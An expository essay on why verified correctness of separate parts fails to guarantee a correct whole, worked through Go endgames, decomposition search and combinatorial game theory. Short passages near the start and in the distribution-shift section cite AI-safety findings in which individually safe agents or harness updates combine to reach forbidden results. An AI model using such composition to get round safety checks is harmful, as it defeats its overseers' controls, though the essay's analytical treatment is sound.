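# Verified competence on closed subproblems and its failure to transfer to open settings

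## What a closed subproblem is and what it means to be verified on one

Engineers and mathematicians often check each part of a large system separately and, if every part gives correct results, infer that the whole will too. The inference is appealing because the parts are usually small enough to check and the whole usually is not. When it is made carelessly, logicians call it the fallacy of composition. *Fallacies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an investigative team whose members are all excellent researchers. The team may still do poor work if its members cannot cooperate.

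The same gap appears in AI systems that developers assemble from separate models and tools. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gave a minimal counterexample to the idea that safe components make a safe assembly. Two agents each have a different capability, and a forbidden result requires both at once, so neither agent can reach it alone but together they can. Logicians and security researchers have known versions of this phenomenon for decades, and Spera does not present it as new. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, cite an older demonstration by McCullough that two secure computer systems can combine into an insecure one. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports a related finding by the experts behind the 2026 International AI Safety Report, that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate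 AI models' real-world performance.

Correct parts sometimes make a correct whole, and the board game Go is a good place to study when they do. Some Go positions split into regions that a program can solve exactly, and programs can then check play on the whole board against a known right answer. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, ask whether such results hold a lesson for medicine and safety-critical engineering. Comparing these results with proposals for overseeing AI, or with safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use), goes beyond their question and needs its own justification.

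### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, or point, of a grid that normally has 19 lines each way. Black starts. Stones don't move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. Stones of the same color that are next to each other along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures it and removes it from the board.

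In Go, a group of stones is alive if its owner can keep it on the board whatever the opponent does, and dead if the owner cannot save it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, but a stone played in either one would have no liberties (adjacent empty points), so most rule sets forbid the move. Many groups are unsettled for much of the game, and whoever moves first near them decides whether they live or die.

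Territory is empty space that only one player's stones border. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Chinese rules, each player then counts their stones on the board plus their territory. Japanese rules count territory and captured stones, and usually produce the same winner. White also receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. Komi is typically 7.5 points, and the half point prevents a draw.

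When a player captures a single stone, the basic ko rule bars the opponent from immediately recapturing if that would restore the previous position. A stricter rule, positional superko, bars placing any stone that would recreate any earlier whole-board position. A blocked player will usually make a threat elsewhere, wait for the reply, and then recapture, so a fight over one stone can involve regions on the far side of the board.

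### Perfect play, exact solvers and learned programs

Go has no dice and no hidden information, so every position has a definite result under perfect play by both sides. That result is the position's minimax value, which is defined by working backward from the end of the game. The value of a finished position is Black's lead in points. When Black is to move, a position's value is the highest value Black can reach in one move, and when White is to move, it is the lowest value White can reach in one move.

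*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) estimates the size of this calculation as b^d lines of play, where b is the number of legal moves per turn and d is the length of the game. For Go, it puts b at about 250 and d at about 150, which gives roughly 10^360 lines. Faster computers would not help much. *Playing Games with Algorithms* (Demaine and Hearn) lists Go among the EXPTIME-complete games, for which every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

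An exact solver is a program that finds the provably best result and move for a position. Husna and Müller (2025) note in *Analysing KataGo* that such solvers exist for Go only on small boards and for endgame puzzles with extra structure. For the puzzles, they used decomposition search, which solves independent regions separately. Kharma and Schintke (2026) worked on small empty boards in *Solving Go under Positional Superko* and established each board's value with two proofs. For example, to show that the 4×7 board is worth 12 points to Black, they need to prove that Black wins when the komi is 11.5 and that White wins when it is 12.5.

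A learned program can play any position without proving anything about it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced the main example, KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the result. A search then grows a tree of continuations, one position at a time. At each step down the tree, it follows the move with the highest score, which is the average predicted result of the positions already explored after that move plus a bonus. The bonus rises with the network's probability for the move and falls as the search visits the move more often. When the search reaches a position outside the tree, it adds the position, evaluates it with the network, and updates the averages for the moves that led to it. The network learned from games the program played against itself, 4.2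 million in Wu's main run.

The network's prediction only approximates the minimax value. One sign of this is that Black wins some games and White wins others when programs of this type play themselves, as Haque and colleagues observe. If both players were perfect and always started from the same position, the result would be the same every game.

### Closed subproblems and open settings

A closed subproblem is a bounded task whose description alone determines which moves are legal, what counts as success and which answer is correct. Late Go endgames provide clear examples. *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames* (Müller and Gasser, 1996) describes positions that divide into areas separated by stones that neither player can capture. If no ko fight remains, play in one area cannot affect the play or the score in another, so the best result in each area depends only on that area.

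A closed problem can still be hard. Go is closed because its rules settle everything about it, yet nobody can solve the game from an empty full-size board.

An open setting is one in which outside events, earlier history, an opponent's choices or an unstated goal can change the right answer. A region of a Go board can be open in all four ways. A capture elsewhere may remove the stones that walled the region off. An earlier position may make a key recapture illegal. The opponent may ignore a move and play in another area, so an analysis that assumes strict alternation will miss lines in which one side moves twice in a row. The stones also do not show whether a player wants the best score or only a safe win, as a player who leads by half a point might. Müller and Gasser remark that playing for a win is often much easier than playing for the best score.

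### Three kinds of verification

Verifying an answer means showing that it is correct, either by a proof or by comparison with known correct answers. In practice, people use "verified" for claims of very different strength.

A proof for one position is a tree that contains one move wherever the eventual winner is to move and every legal move wherever the loser is to move. Every branch ends in a position that the winner has won. Kharma and Schintke produced such a proof for the five-by-five board in 16 minutes on six processor threads. The proof is conclusive, but only for that board. A different komi, an extra stone or, under superko, a different history would make a different problem.

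A proof for a class of positions covers cases that nobody has searched. For corridors, the narrow passages that are common in endgames, Müller and Gasser rely on a general result that a move is better the closer it is to the entrance. A program can therefore discard the deeper moves without examining them. Benson's algorithm tests whether stones and territory are safe, and Wu notes that a version of it can prove an area safe even if the opponent makes unlimited moves in a row. But these proofs depend on assumptions. Benson's analysis of territory assumes that the owner can always capture intruders, and superko can forbid the capture.

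A high score against known answers is weaker verification because it covers only a sample of cases. With one network and one search setting, KataGo found a correct move in 98.3 percent of 126 endgame positions and in 73.6 percent of 22 original puzzles. Husna and Müller think this is probably because many positions in the larger set have four to ten winning moves, while the puzzles have one or two. The score also depends on what the testers count as an error. In their chess tests, Haque and colleagues counted only moves that changed the outcome, so a slow route to a win was not an error.

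When a task has many steps, the chance of completing it without a mistake is also lower than the score on each step. If errors were independent, a player that chose correctly 98 percent of the time would get through thirty critical moves without a mistake only about 55 percent of the time. A proof's guarantee does not weaken as the number of steps grows, though the proof can still establish the wrong property.

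### The four conditions

However strong the verification, what it establishes about a part reaches the whole only through further premises. The inference needs four.

1. Local correctness: the answer to each part is correct for that part taken by itself. A household adds up its spending month by month, and someone misreads a receipt in March. The total for the year is wrong, although the other eleven months and the addition are right.

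2. Closure: nothing outside a part changes its correct answer. A traveler picks the right train for each leg of a journey from an accurate timetable. The first train runs late, and the train she chose for the second leg is no longer the right one.

3. Goal match: succeeding at the part's own goal is what the whole requires of it. A family moving house sets out to pack every box as full as it will go, and does so. On the day of the move nobody can lift the boxes.

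4. A sound combination rule: the procedure that turns answers to the parts into an answer for the whole gives a correct result whenever its inputs are correct. A shop takes 20 percent off a coat and then a further 10 percent off the reduced price. A customer who adds the two figures expects to save 30 percent and saves 28.

The conclusion follows if all four premises hold: each answer is right, it stays right in its surroundings, it answers the question that the whole depends on, and the rule turns right answers into a right result. The logic is close to trivial, so any dispute will be about the premises. A solver's proof about a region supports only local correctness. The other premises need their own evidence, which may also be a proof. For example, Benson's test can show that the stones around a region are safe from capture, which supports closure.

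The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Two errors in a sum can cancel, and a majority vote of five judges can be right even if one judge is wrong. Relying on this requires a further argument about how many errors, and what kinds, the combination rule tolerates.

Whether a subproblem is closed also depends on how it is stated. Suppose two housemates each ask whether the wiring can carry an electric heater, each correctly answers yes for an otherwise idle circuit, and the fuse blows when both heaters are on. Their questions were not closed, because the second heater changed the right answer about the first. Had they asked how much current each heater draws, both questions would have been closed, and the only remaining mistake would have been forgetting to add the currents. The question about Spera's agents can be restated in the same way, by asking which capabilities an agent holds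 instead of whether it can reach the forbidden result, since only the second answer depends on which other agents are present.

Müller and Gasser do something similar in Go. The best result in a region under alternating play is not a closed question, because either player may play elsewhere. Their program therefore works out every local sequence, including those in which one side moves several times in a row, and the rule for combining regions accounts for whose turn it is. Much of the work of combining solutions to the parts into a solution to the whole is finding a restatement like this one, and one may not exist.

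### The contrast with distribution shift

When a system does well in tests and badly in use, machine-learning researchers commonly attribute this to distribution shift, meaning that the data the system meets in use differ statistically from the data it learned from. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier that trains on photographs of dogs and then faces drawings of dogs. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a medical imaging model from one hospital that may do poorly on another hospital's scans because the equipment, patients or imaging procedures differ. In both cases the system gets the part itself wrong, whether the dog or the scan, so the condition that fails, of the four, is local correctness.

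If closure, goal match or the combination rule fails, the answer to the subproblem is still correct. An exact solver is the clearest example, since it has no training data for new positions to differ from. Its answer for a walled-off region of a game is still correct for the problem it solved if the wall later falls, but a player who relies on that answer can still lose the game.

Examples from AI systems are less tidy. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) examines updates to the components of a harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools. It tested updates in threes, keeping a trio only if the original system, each update alone and each pair of updates stayed safe and useful. Some of these trios produced a safety violation once all three updates were active, so testing the updates singly or in pairs would have missed it. In some cases the cause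 may be a distribution shift inside the system, since each component now receives unfamiliar inputs from the other two. This can be tested by checking whether each component's output was correct for the input it actually received. A shift is a plausible cause if an output was wrong, but if they were all correct, the fault lies in how the parts fit together.

One type of distribution shift, concept shift, comes close to a failure of closure. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as a change in the relation between input and correct answer, and separates it from changes in the inputs and in how common each label is. The survey mentions a model from before 2023 that may favor Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked which team Messi plays for. The model is wrong on the question as asked, so this counts as distribution shift. But the question was never closed,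 because Messi could change clubs at any time. If the question had included a date, the old answer would have stayed correct.

The two diagnoses require different fixes. Training a classifier on drawings, or on the second hospital's scans, may well restore its accuracy. But the traveler whose train was late had read her timetable correctly, so more training on timetables would not have helped her.

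## Solving independent Go endgames separately

When a late Go position splits into walled-off regions and no ko fight remains, all four conditions can hold. A program can then solve each region separately and combine the results into provably perfect play on the whole board. This uses combinatorial game theory, which John Conway, Elwyn Berlekamp and others developed for two-player games without chance or hidden information.

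### Sums of games

A subgame is a region that the players can play out without affecting any other region. A sum of games is several subgames played together. On each turn, a player moves in exactly one subgame. The players alternate turns in the sum, but one player may make consecutive moves in the same subgame if the other plays elsewhere.

Rappaport (1993), in *Mathematical Go*, introduces the idea with Domineering, a game in which one player places dominoes vertically on a grid and the other places them horizontally. The player who cannot move loses. The dominoes gradually divide the board into separate areas, which can never merge because players never remove dominoes. In Go, however, a capture can remove the stones that separate two areas.

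How much a player needs to know about each subgame depends on the game. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from a single heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. To find the winner, write the heap sizes in binary and add them without carrying. Heaps of three, four and five (011, 100 and 101) give 010. The player to move can win whenever the result is not zero, here by taking two objects from the heap of three to make the result zero. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available. In any impartial game that the last player to move wins, one number per subgame, called its Grundy number, is enough to work out who wins the combined game. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) uses this result to shrink the search.

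Go is not impartial, since Black and White place different stones and want opposite scores. One number per region is generally not enough.

The rule for combining subgames depends on the goal of the whole game, even when the subgames are independent. *Combinatorial Game Theory, Well-Tempered Scoring Games, and a Knot Game* (Johnson, 2018) analyzes a game played on a drawing of a tangled loop. The players take turns deciding which strand passes on top at each crossing. One player wants the finished loop to be knotted, and the other wants it to come undone. When several drawings are joined into one loop, they do not interact, but the player who wants a knot needs one in only one drawing, while the other must prevent a knot in all of them. The rule in Go is simpler, since the final score is the sum of the scores in the regions.

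### The steps of decomposition search

*Computer Go as a Sum of Local Games* (Müller, 1995) applies this theory in Explorer, a program that plays late endgames perfectly. *Decomposition Search* (Müller, 1999) presents the underlying method as a general method for games that split into independent subgames.

The program first looks for stones that the opponent cannot capture and territory that the opponent cannot successfully invade. Niu and Müller note in *An Improved Safety Solver for Computer Go* that most Go programs estimate safety with rules of thumb, whereas a correct evaluation needs a proof. Benson's algorithm provides the strictest proof, because it assumes that the owner never replies. Other tests assume that the owner answers each attacking move, so they recognize more stones as safe. *Improving Search in Go Using Bounded Static Safety* (2022) describes one such test, for safety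 under local alternating play. Safe territory has a fixed value. In Müller and Gasser's example, Black has six points of it and White has four, so the settled part of the board is worth two points to Black.

Next, the program sets aside the safe stones and territory. Each connected piece of the remaining board is a subgame, and the example has seven.

The program then searches each region separately. At every position it tries moves by both colors, because players need not alternate within a region. A region of *n* points allows roughly 2ⁿ × *n*! sequences, or about 3.7 billion for ten points. But many sequences lead to the same arrangement of stones, and ten points have at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, arrangements. The program therefore avoids most of the work by storing the positions it has already examined. It also discards moves that are provably worse than others, and if a move cuts the region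 in two, it analyzes the halves separately.

When the local search reaches a position with no useful moves left, the program counts the score. It then works backward to a combinatorial value for the region. The value {a | b} describes a position that Black can turn into a and White can turn into b. Positive numbers are good for Black. One region in the example has the value {{0 | −2} | −3}. If White moves first, White gets three points. If Black moves first, the value becomes {0 | −2}. A second Black move would then leave White with no points, while a White reply would give White two.

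The program has to keep the whole expression, as a comparison with a simpler region worth {−2 | −3} shows. If the players strictly alternate inside the region, both regions score −2 when Black starts and −3 when White starts. The results differ when there is also a region worth {1 | 0}, where Black gains a point by moving first, and Black begins. With the simpler region, the total is −2 whichever region Black chooses. With the original region, Black plays there first and threatens to wipe out White's two points. White's best move is to answer, Black then takes the extra point in the other region, and the total is −1. A program that stored only the two alternating scores would treat the original and simpler regions as interchangeable and would sometimes be a point off.

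Finally, the program uses the values to compare how much each available move improves its region, a quantity called the incentive. If one move is clearly best, the program plays it. Otherwise, it runs a further search to choose a move.

This procedure meets all four conditions. The exhaustive local search provides local correctness by establishing the value of each region. Safe walls and the absence of ko provide closure. The combination rule is a theorem of the theory that perfect play in a sum depends only on the values of its subgames, so the program can replace each region with its value without affecting perfect play. The procedure meets the goal match condition because the local search aims at the region's full value and leaves the choice between the best local score and the first move elsewhere to the last step. Müller and Gasser describe a conflict between these two aims, so a program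 that pursued the best score in every region could lose points overall.

### Chilling a corridor

Combinatorial values can become unwieldy. The sum of Müller and Gasser's seven small regions takes several hundred characters to print. Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go* (1994) describes a technique called chilling, which simplifies the values by deducting one point from a player for each move they make.

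In a corridor of two empty points, safe black stones line both sides and the closed end, and a safe white stone stands at the open end. If Black plays at the entrance, one point of territory remains, so the position is worth 1 to Black. If White plays there, the last point touches stones of both colors and belongs to nobody, so the position is worth 0. After the tax, Black's move is worth 1 − 1 = 0 and White's is worth 0 + 1 = 1, so the chilled value is {0 | 1}. Neither player now gains by moving, and the theory assigns such a position the simplest number between the two results, which is ½.

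If the board has two of these corridors, whoever starts plays in one and the opponent plays in the other, so Black gets exactly one point in total, an average of half a point per corridor.

The value of a longer corridor can be calculated from that of a shorter one. In a corridor of three points, Black can secure two points by closing the entrance, or White can reduce it to a corridor of two, whose chilled value is ½. After the tax, these options become {1 | 1½}, and the corridor's chilled value is the simplest number between them, 1¼. The same calculation gives 2⅛ for a corridor of four. *Like Cheating on an Exam*, a post on a Go forum, lists the same values.

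Players can work out the final score from these values without any search. Four corridors of three points are worth 4 × 1¼ = 5 points to Black, and playing them out confirms that Black gets five whoever starts. Three such corridors are worth 3¾ points. Black gets four by moving first and three if White moves first, so the fraction is rounded in favor of the player whose turn it is. Müller and Gasser describe chilling as a one-to-one mapping, so the program can recover the original values afterward.

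### The comparison with full-board search

Müller compared decomposition search with alpha-beta search, a standard form of minimax search that skips branches that cannot affect the result. Müller's slides for a talk also titled *Decomposition Search* give the number of positions, or nodes, that each method generated for an endgame with six regions. Müller made smaller versions of the same problem by replacing some of the regions with settled territory.

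| Unsettled regions | Unsettled points | Nodes, decomposition search | Nodes, alpha-beta |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 21 | 39 |
| 2 | 7 | 26 | 526 |
| 3 | 10 | 31 | 5,905 |
| 4 | 16 | 42 | 1,097,589 |
| 5 | 18 | 45 | 10,243,613 |
| 6 | 20 | 48 | 463,941,123 |

With one region there is nothing to split, and the two methods need similar numbers of nodes. Adding the sixth region, which has only two points, added three nodes to decomposition search but made the alpha-beta search 45 times larger. Alpha-beta has to search all the ways in which moves in different regions can be interleaved, so its work grows exponentially with the size of the whole problem, while the work of the local searches grows exponentially only with the size of each region.

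The node counts cover the local searches but not the work of combining their results. For a harder problem on a full-size board, with 29 regions, the local searches generated 420 nodes and took 0.4 seconds. The complete solution took 1.1 seconds, so more than half of the time went to other steps. The program still found a perfect line of play 62 moves long, whereas alpha-beta already became impractical with about 15 moves remaining in Müller's 1999 experiments.

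Strong players also find these positions difficult. According to Rappaport, Berlekamp claimed to be a weak Go player but repeatedly beat professionals in specially constructed endgames, playing either side. *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) recounts one such match, in which Berlekamp beat a Japanese champion, set up the same position with the colors reversed, and won again.

### What people had to prepare by hand

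The 29-region problem and the other standard tests come from a set of 22 problems in Berlekamp and Wolfe's book. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play. Haque and colleagues note that in the original versions, people verified by hand that the regions were independent. The solver instead needed walls that it could prove safe, so the researchers used modified versions of the problems.

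Müller and Gasser show that even a small weakness can prevent regions from being solved separately. In one of Berlekamp's problems, several white stones separate three regions, and these stones would die if Black made every move in all three. White is unlikely to allow this, but the possibility weakly links the regions, so a strict safety test has to treat them as one large region. Adding a single stone removes the link, and Müller and Gasser use the resulting position as their worked example.

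Husna and Müller say the modifications leave the local values unchanged. In Husna's example problem, the original and modified versions also have the same single winning move. KataGo, which does not need the regions to be separate, found a correct move about equally often in the original and modified sets.

Changing a problem in this way is legitimate, but the solver's proof then applies only to the modified position. Applying the answer to the original position requires assuming that the weak links between regions never matter under perfect play, and the evidence for that assumption is human analysis. In both cases a person supplied the closure condition, either by judging that the regions were independent or by editing the board until a program could prove that they were.

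### How often real positions qualify

In his slides, Müller gives reasons for and against considering these endgame studies real Go. The local situations and their values are realistic, but the regions are fully independent, every territory is completely safe, and there is almost no ko. In a real game, players are often still fighting over the safety of groups while they calculate the endgame. Müller and Gasser likewise write that many real endgames do not suit exact analysis, because the regions are too large or a ko is on the board.

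A region with a ko can sometimes still be solved exactly. Müller and Gasser's program can calculate a lower bound for the region by forbidding Black any move that leads to a repetition, and an upper bound by forbidding White the same. If the bounds agree, the ko makes no difference and the value is exact. If they differ, the program can detect that its answer is incomplete, which is more useful than a single number that might be wrong. In the most complicated ko position Müller and Gasser report, the bounds differ, but their average values are only 1/32 of a point apart.

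No one seems to have published a count of how often positions from real games meet the requirements. Researchers could make one by running a safety test on a large collection of games and recording when every unsettled region first becomes separate and small enough to search. The figure would depend heavily on the stage of the game. Most boards presumably qualify just before the end, but few points are left to win by then.

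The closest measurement comes from Kishimoto and Müller's *Dynamic Decomposition Search*, which studies a different task, determining whether a player can make one eye in an enclosed area. Their solver checks for a split at each new position in the search, while the original method splits the board only once, at the start. In the hard problems, between 16 and 50 percent of the positions searched could be split. The program generated these positions while exploring one enclosed area, and sensible players would never reach many of them, so the percentages cannot be taken as the share of real endgames that qualify.

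Their timings are better evidence of how much splitting helps. On problems that Kishimoto and Müller built to be completely or mostly separated from the start, the new solver was 66 times faster than the old one. On 157 ordinary problems not designed for splitting, it was only 1.2 times faster overall, and on some it was slower. On one of the ordinary problems, though, it found splits at 35 percent of positions and finished in 7.5 seconds instead of 35.6. This contrast between designed and ordinary problems is a reason to be careful with Müller's node counts for endgames too, because he obtained them on a position that splits perfectly.

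### Programs that estimate the local answers

If few positions meet the strict requirements, Müller and Gasser suggest relaxing them by treating nearly safe stones as safe, so that the program can divide a large region into smaller ones. For regions too big to search fully, they suggest examining only the promising moves. The result is still guaranteed to be a correct bound on the value if the program omits moves by just one player, but not if it omits moves by both.

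Frejlak (2024), in *Combinatorial Game Theory Meets Deep Learning*, takes the second approach much further by using a neural network to predict the best local moves. The program examines only a few continuations in each region and uses them to calculate how much a move there is worth. Frejlak trained the network on KataGo's self-play games and used KataGo's own network to divide those boards into regions. Explorer could handle only small, tightly bounded regions because it checked every variation. Frejlak's program can analyze large regions without firm borders, which are common in real games, and Frejlak describes it as the first to do so.

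This method gives up the proof of correctness. Frejlak states that the move values are accurate provided that the network's predictions are correct, and nothing guarantees that they are. If the network overlooks the best local reply, the error is local, and a full search of the region could in principle expose it. An error in dividing the board is harder to catch this way, because each region's value could be exactly right for the region as drawn and the chosen move could still lose if two of the regions were connected.

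## Choosing a global move when every local answer is known

Even when the walls are safe, there is no ko, and a solver has analyzed every region exactly, a player still has to decide where to move next. Decomposition search can choose correctly because it stores the full value of each region. People and simpler programs usually summarize a region by its best move or its urgency. These summaries can be correct for every region and still lead to the wrong move on the whole board.

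### Temperature and mean value

In region X = {6 | −6}, whoever moves first wins six points. In region Y = {{23 | 3} | 0}, if White moves first, neither side gains any points. If Black moves first, Black threatens to win 23 points, but White can reply to limit the gain to three.

Chilling charges a player one point per move. Raising this charge shows how urgent a move in a region is. The region's temperature is the charge at which it no longer matters who moves there first, and its mean value is the result at that charge. If the charge in X is t, the result is 6 − t when Black moves first and −6 + t when White does. Both results are 0 at t = 6, so X has temperature 6 and mean value 0.

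If Black moves first in Y, Black pays t to make the threat and White pays t to answer it, which is worthwhile for White as long as t is below 10. The payments cancel and the result is 3. If White moves first, the result is 0 + t. The two results are equal at t = 3, so Y has temperature 3 and mean value 3. Yedwab (1985), in *On Playing Well in a Sum of Games*, describes the mean as the worth of a region apart from the advantage of moving first in it. The mean is also the average result per copy when the players play many copies together.

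Black now moves first with both regions on the board. If Black takes X, which is hotter, White moves in Y, and Black ends with 6 + 0 = 6 points. If Black starts in Y, White has to reply there, because taking X instead would leave Black with 23 − 6 = 17. Black then takes X and ends with 3 + 6 = 9. Black therefore scores three points fewer here by always playing in the hottest region.

Even the mean and temperature together do not determine the right move. The region {6 | 0} has the same mean and temperature as Y, both 3, but replacing Y with it reverses the decision. Black should now take X first, for a total of 6, since starting in the other region gives 6 − 6 = 0.

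A thermograph contains more information, because it graphs a region's result at every possible charge, with one line for each starting player. But *The Economist's View of Combinatorial Games* (Berlekamp, 1996) shows that even thermographs omit information that can affect the result. Let A be {1 | −1}, and let B be the same except that Black may also move to {2 | 0}. A and B have identical thermographs. With two copies of A, the players take one each and the total is 0. With one A and one B, Black can start by moving to {2 | 0}. White can then cancel that threat or take A, but not both, and Black ends one point ahead either way.

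### Comparing moves by their incentives

The incentive of a Black move is the region's value after the move minus its value before, and the subtraction is reversed for White. An incentive is usually a game rather than a number. Black's incentive in X is 6 − {6 | −6}, which equals {12 | 0}. The move is worth 12 points compared with letting White take X, and nothing if Black would have taken X anyway.

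One game is at least as great as another if having it instead never leaves Black worse off, whatever else is on the board and whoever moves next. The incentive of a Black move is the difference between the whole position after the move and the position before it, so a greater incentive always leaves Black with a greater position. Müller and Li explain in *Locally Informed Global Search for Sums of Combinatorial Games* that a move is therefore optimal if its incentive is at least as great as every other move's.

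Black's incentive in Y dominates the one in X. If White answers the threat, Black has secured three points and can still take X. If White ignores it, Black can gain another 20 points in Y, which is more than the 12-point difference between winning and losing X. Adding more regions might make a third move better than both, but would never make X better than Y for Black.

Incentives are only partially ordered, however. For some pairs of moves, neither incentive is at least as great as the other, and each move is better in some surroundings. For example, whether White should start in X or Y depends on how many copies of X there are. With one copy of each region, White should start in X. Black then makes the threat in Y, White answers, and the total is −6 + 3 = −3. Starting in Y would let Black take X for a total of 6. With two copies of X and one of Y, White should start in Y. The players then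 take one X each, and the total is 0. If White takes an X first instead, Black makes the threat in Y, White answers, and Black takes the other X, for a total of −6 + 3 + 6 = 3.

Comparing the regions in pairs does not reliably identify the best move either. Yedwab gives three regions, {{56 | 0} | −60}, {{34 | 0} | −70} and {{32 | 0} | −24}. When the first is on the board with only one of the others, Black should start in the first. When all three are present, Black should start in the second, for a total of −28, because starting in either of the others gives −38.

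If no incentive dominates, the program has to search. Müller and Li measured how much local information helps by timing batches of 100 sums, built from random regions that last at most two moves each. Adding up the full values of the regions took 148 seconds for sums of four regions and ran out of memory at five. An alpha-beta search that tried the hottest moves first solved sums of nine regions in 131 seconds, and discarding moves with dominated incentives cut this to about eight seconds. The improved search's time still grew quickly, reaching 772 seconds for sums of thirteen regions.

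Ranking moves by temperature put an optimal move first in about 91 percent of the positions that Müller and Li examined in detail. That makes temperature useful for deciding what to search first, but a player who relied on it alone would choose a suboptimal move in about one in eleven of those positions.

### Wolfe's hardness theorem

The search takes so much computation partly because the problem itself is hard, not just because current programs are weak. Wolfe (2002), in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard*, proved that choosing the right move can be extremely hard even when live stones wall off every region and each region has a small game tree.

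PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A method is fast if its running time also grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Demaine and Hearn consider fast methods for all of PSPACE even less likely than P = NP, which would mean fast methods for a smaller class of problems and which most computer scientists already doubt.

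Wolfe's proof translates a logic game into a Go endgame. In the logic game, two players take turns setting variables to true or false, and the first player wants a given formula to be true. In the endgame, most of the regions have the same form as Y or its mirror image. Their temperatures are far enough apart that the players must play the regions in a set order or lose too many points. Each player's choice between two regions corresponds to setting a variable, and it determines which of two smaller regions remains for later. Black can win the endgame exactly when the first player can win the logic game.

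Lockwood Morris had already proved a similar result for sums of small abstract games in 1981, and Yedwab proved that regions lasting only two moves are enough. These results were hard to apply to a Go board because they use enormous scores, and a region worth a million points needs a board of roughly that size. Morris suggested using fractions, but Yedwab objected that final scores in Go are always whole numbers. Wolfe made fractions work by using corridors. The fraction in a corridor's chilled value halves with each extra point of length, so a small group of corridors can encode a number with many binary digits.

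The theorem rules out a fast method that plays every endgame of this kind perfectly, unless every problem in PSPACE has one. It describes how the worst-case work grows as boards get larger without limit. A standard board has a fixed size, so the theorem does not show that any particular position on it is hard, or that hard positions are common in real games. Some large sums are easy, such as the 29-region endgame that decomposition search solved in about a second.

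Yedwab's results suggest that the difficulty comes from the number of regions like Y. A sum of only regions like X is easy, because the best move is always the one with the most points at stake. The sum remains manageable with a fixed number of regions like Y, however many regions like X it has. Wolfe's positions contain many threats, arranged so that each affects the choice among the rest.

In terms of the four conditions, the combination rule in Wolfe's positions is still sound, but applying it may take too long. Anyone who relies on a whole assembled from verified parts therefore needs to know that the rule is correct and that it can be applied in the time available.

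### An error bound that does not grow

Accepting a small error makes the problem much easier. In *Mean Play of Sums of Positional Games*, Hanner (1959) proved bounds on the result of any sum of games in which positions cannot repeat, a condition that excludes ko. Let M be the sum of the regions' means and T the highest temperature of any single region. If Black moves first, the result under perfect play is at least M and at most M + T. If White moves first, it is at least M − T and at most M.

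With X and Y, M is 3 and T is 6. If Black moves first, the result must therefore lie between 3 and 9, and it is 9. If White moves first, the result must lie between −3 and 3, and it is −3. Adding a hundred more copies of X would leave both ranges unchanged, because each copy has mean 0 and temperature 6.

The reason is easiest to see with regions of the form {x | −x}. Yedwab compares these to coins on a table, following a book by Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy. The players take turns picking up the largest remaining coin, so Black's lead at the end is

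x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + …

where the coins run from largest to smallest. Grouping the terms as (x₁ − x₂) + (x₃ − x₄) + … shows that the lead is never negative. Grouping them as x₁ − (x₂ − x₃) − … shows that it is never more than x₁. However many coins there are, most of the later gains cancel.

Threats complicate this, because a move can make a region hotter. *Bounding Game Temperature using Confusion Intervals* (2019) gives this as one reason temperature is hard to calculate. For example, Black's first move in Y raises Y's temperature from 3 to 10. Hanner's proof handles threats with an imaginary charge, equal at first to the highest temperature on the board. Suppose Black moves first and chooses each move as if the charge were real. Whenever White plays in a region and leaves it hotter than the charge, Black answers there. Play within each region then alternates, as it would if that region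 were the whole game.

This continues until no region needs an answer. If the players have made equally many moves, the sum of the means is at least as high as before and Black is to move again. If Black has made one extra move, the sum has risen by at least the charge, and White's advantage from moving next is no greater than that. Black then repeats the process with a new charge based on the current temperatures. By the end of the game, Black has at least M points. White can use the same method to hold Black to M + T. The charge is not deducted from either player's score. The players use it only to decide when to answer a threat.

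John Milnor's earlier bound, from 1953, lacks this property. Yedwab compares the two on sums of two, three and four regions. The gap between Milnor's limits grows from 40 points to 75 and then 100, while the gap between Hanner's stays at 30.

Yedwab also improved the bound by replacing the highest temperature with the second highest. In the example, this narrows Black's range from 3–9 to 6–9. The lower limit is 6 because Black can take X for six points, and White's next move can then reduce Y by at most three points from its mean of 3.

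All of this assumes that the local analyses are exact. The effect of wrong local answers is a separate question, and it is central to proposals to oversee AI through debate.

### Strategies that stay within the bound

Hanner's proof also gives a way to play. Berlekamp describes a simple version called Sentestrat, after *sente*, the Go term for a move the opponent needs to answer. If the opponent's last move left a region hotter than the current charge, the player answers there. Otherwise the player moves in the hottest region. After Black makes the threat in Y, that region's temperature of 10 exceeds the charge of 6, so White correctly answers there instead of taking X.

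Always playing in the hottest region, a strategy called Hotstrat, does not guarantee even the sum of the means. In one of Hanner's examples, that sum is 9. Black starts in one region, and White makes a threat in the other. The first region now has temperature 7 and the second has temperature 6. If Black follows Hotstrat and plays in the first region again, Black ends with 8 points, but answering White's threat gives Black at least 10.

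In practice the difference may be small. Müller and Li played several strategies against a perfect opponent, including Hotstrat and Thermostrat, which uses thermographs and has a proven error bound. On sums of thirteen two-move regions, Hotstrat and Thermostrat both lost about two points per game on average. One of their example regions, {{114 | 66} | {49 | 0}}, has a temperature of almost 33, so the bound would have allowed much larger losses.

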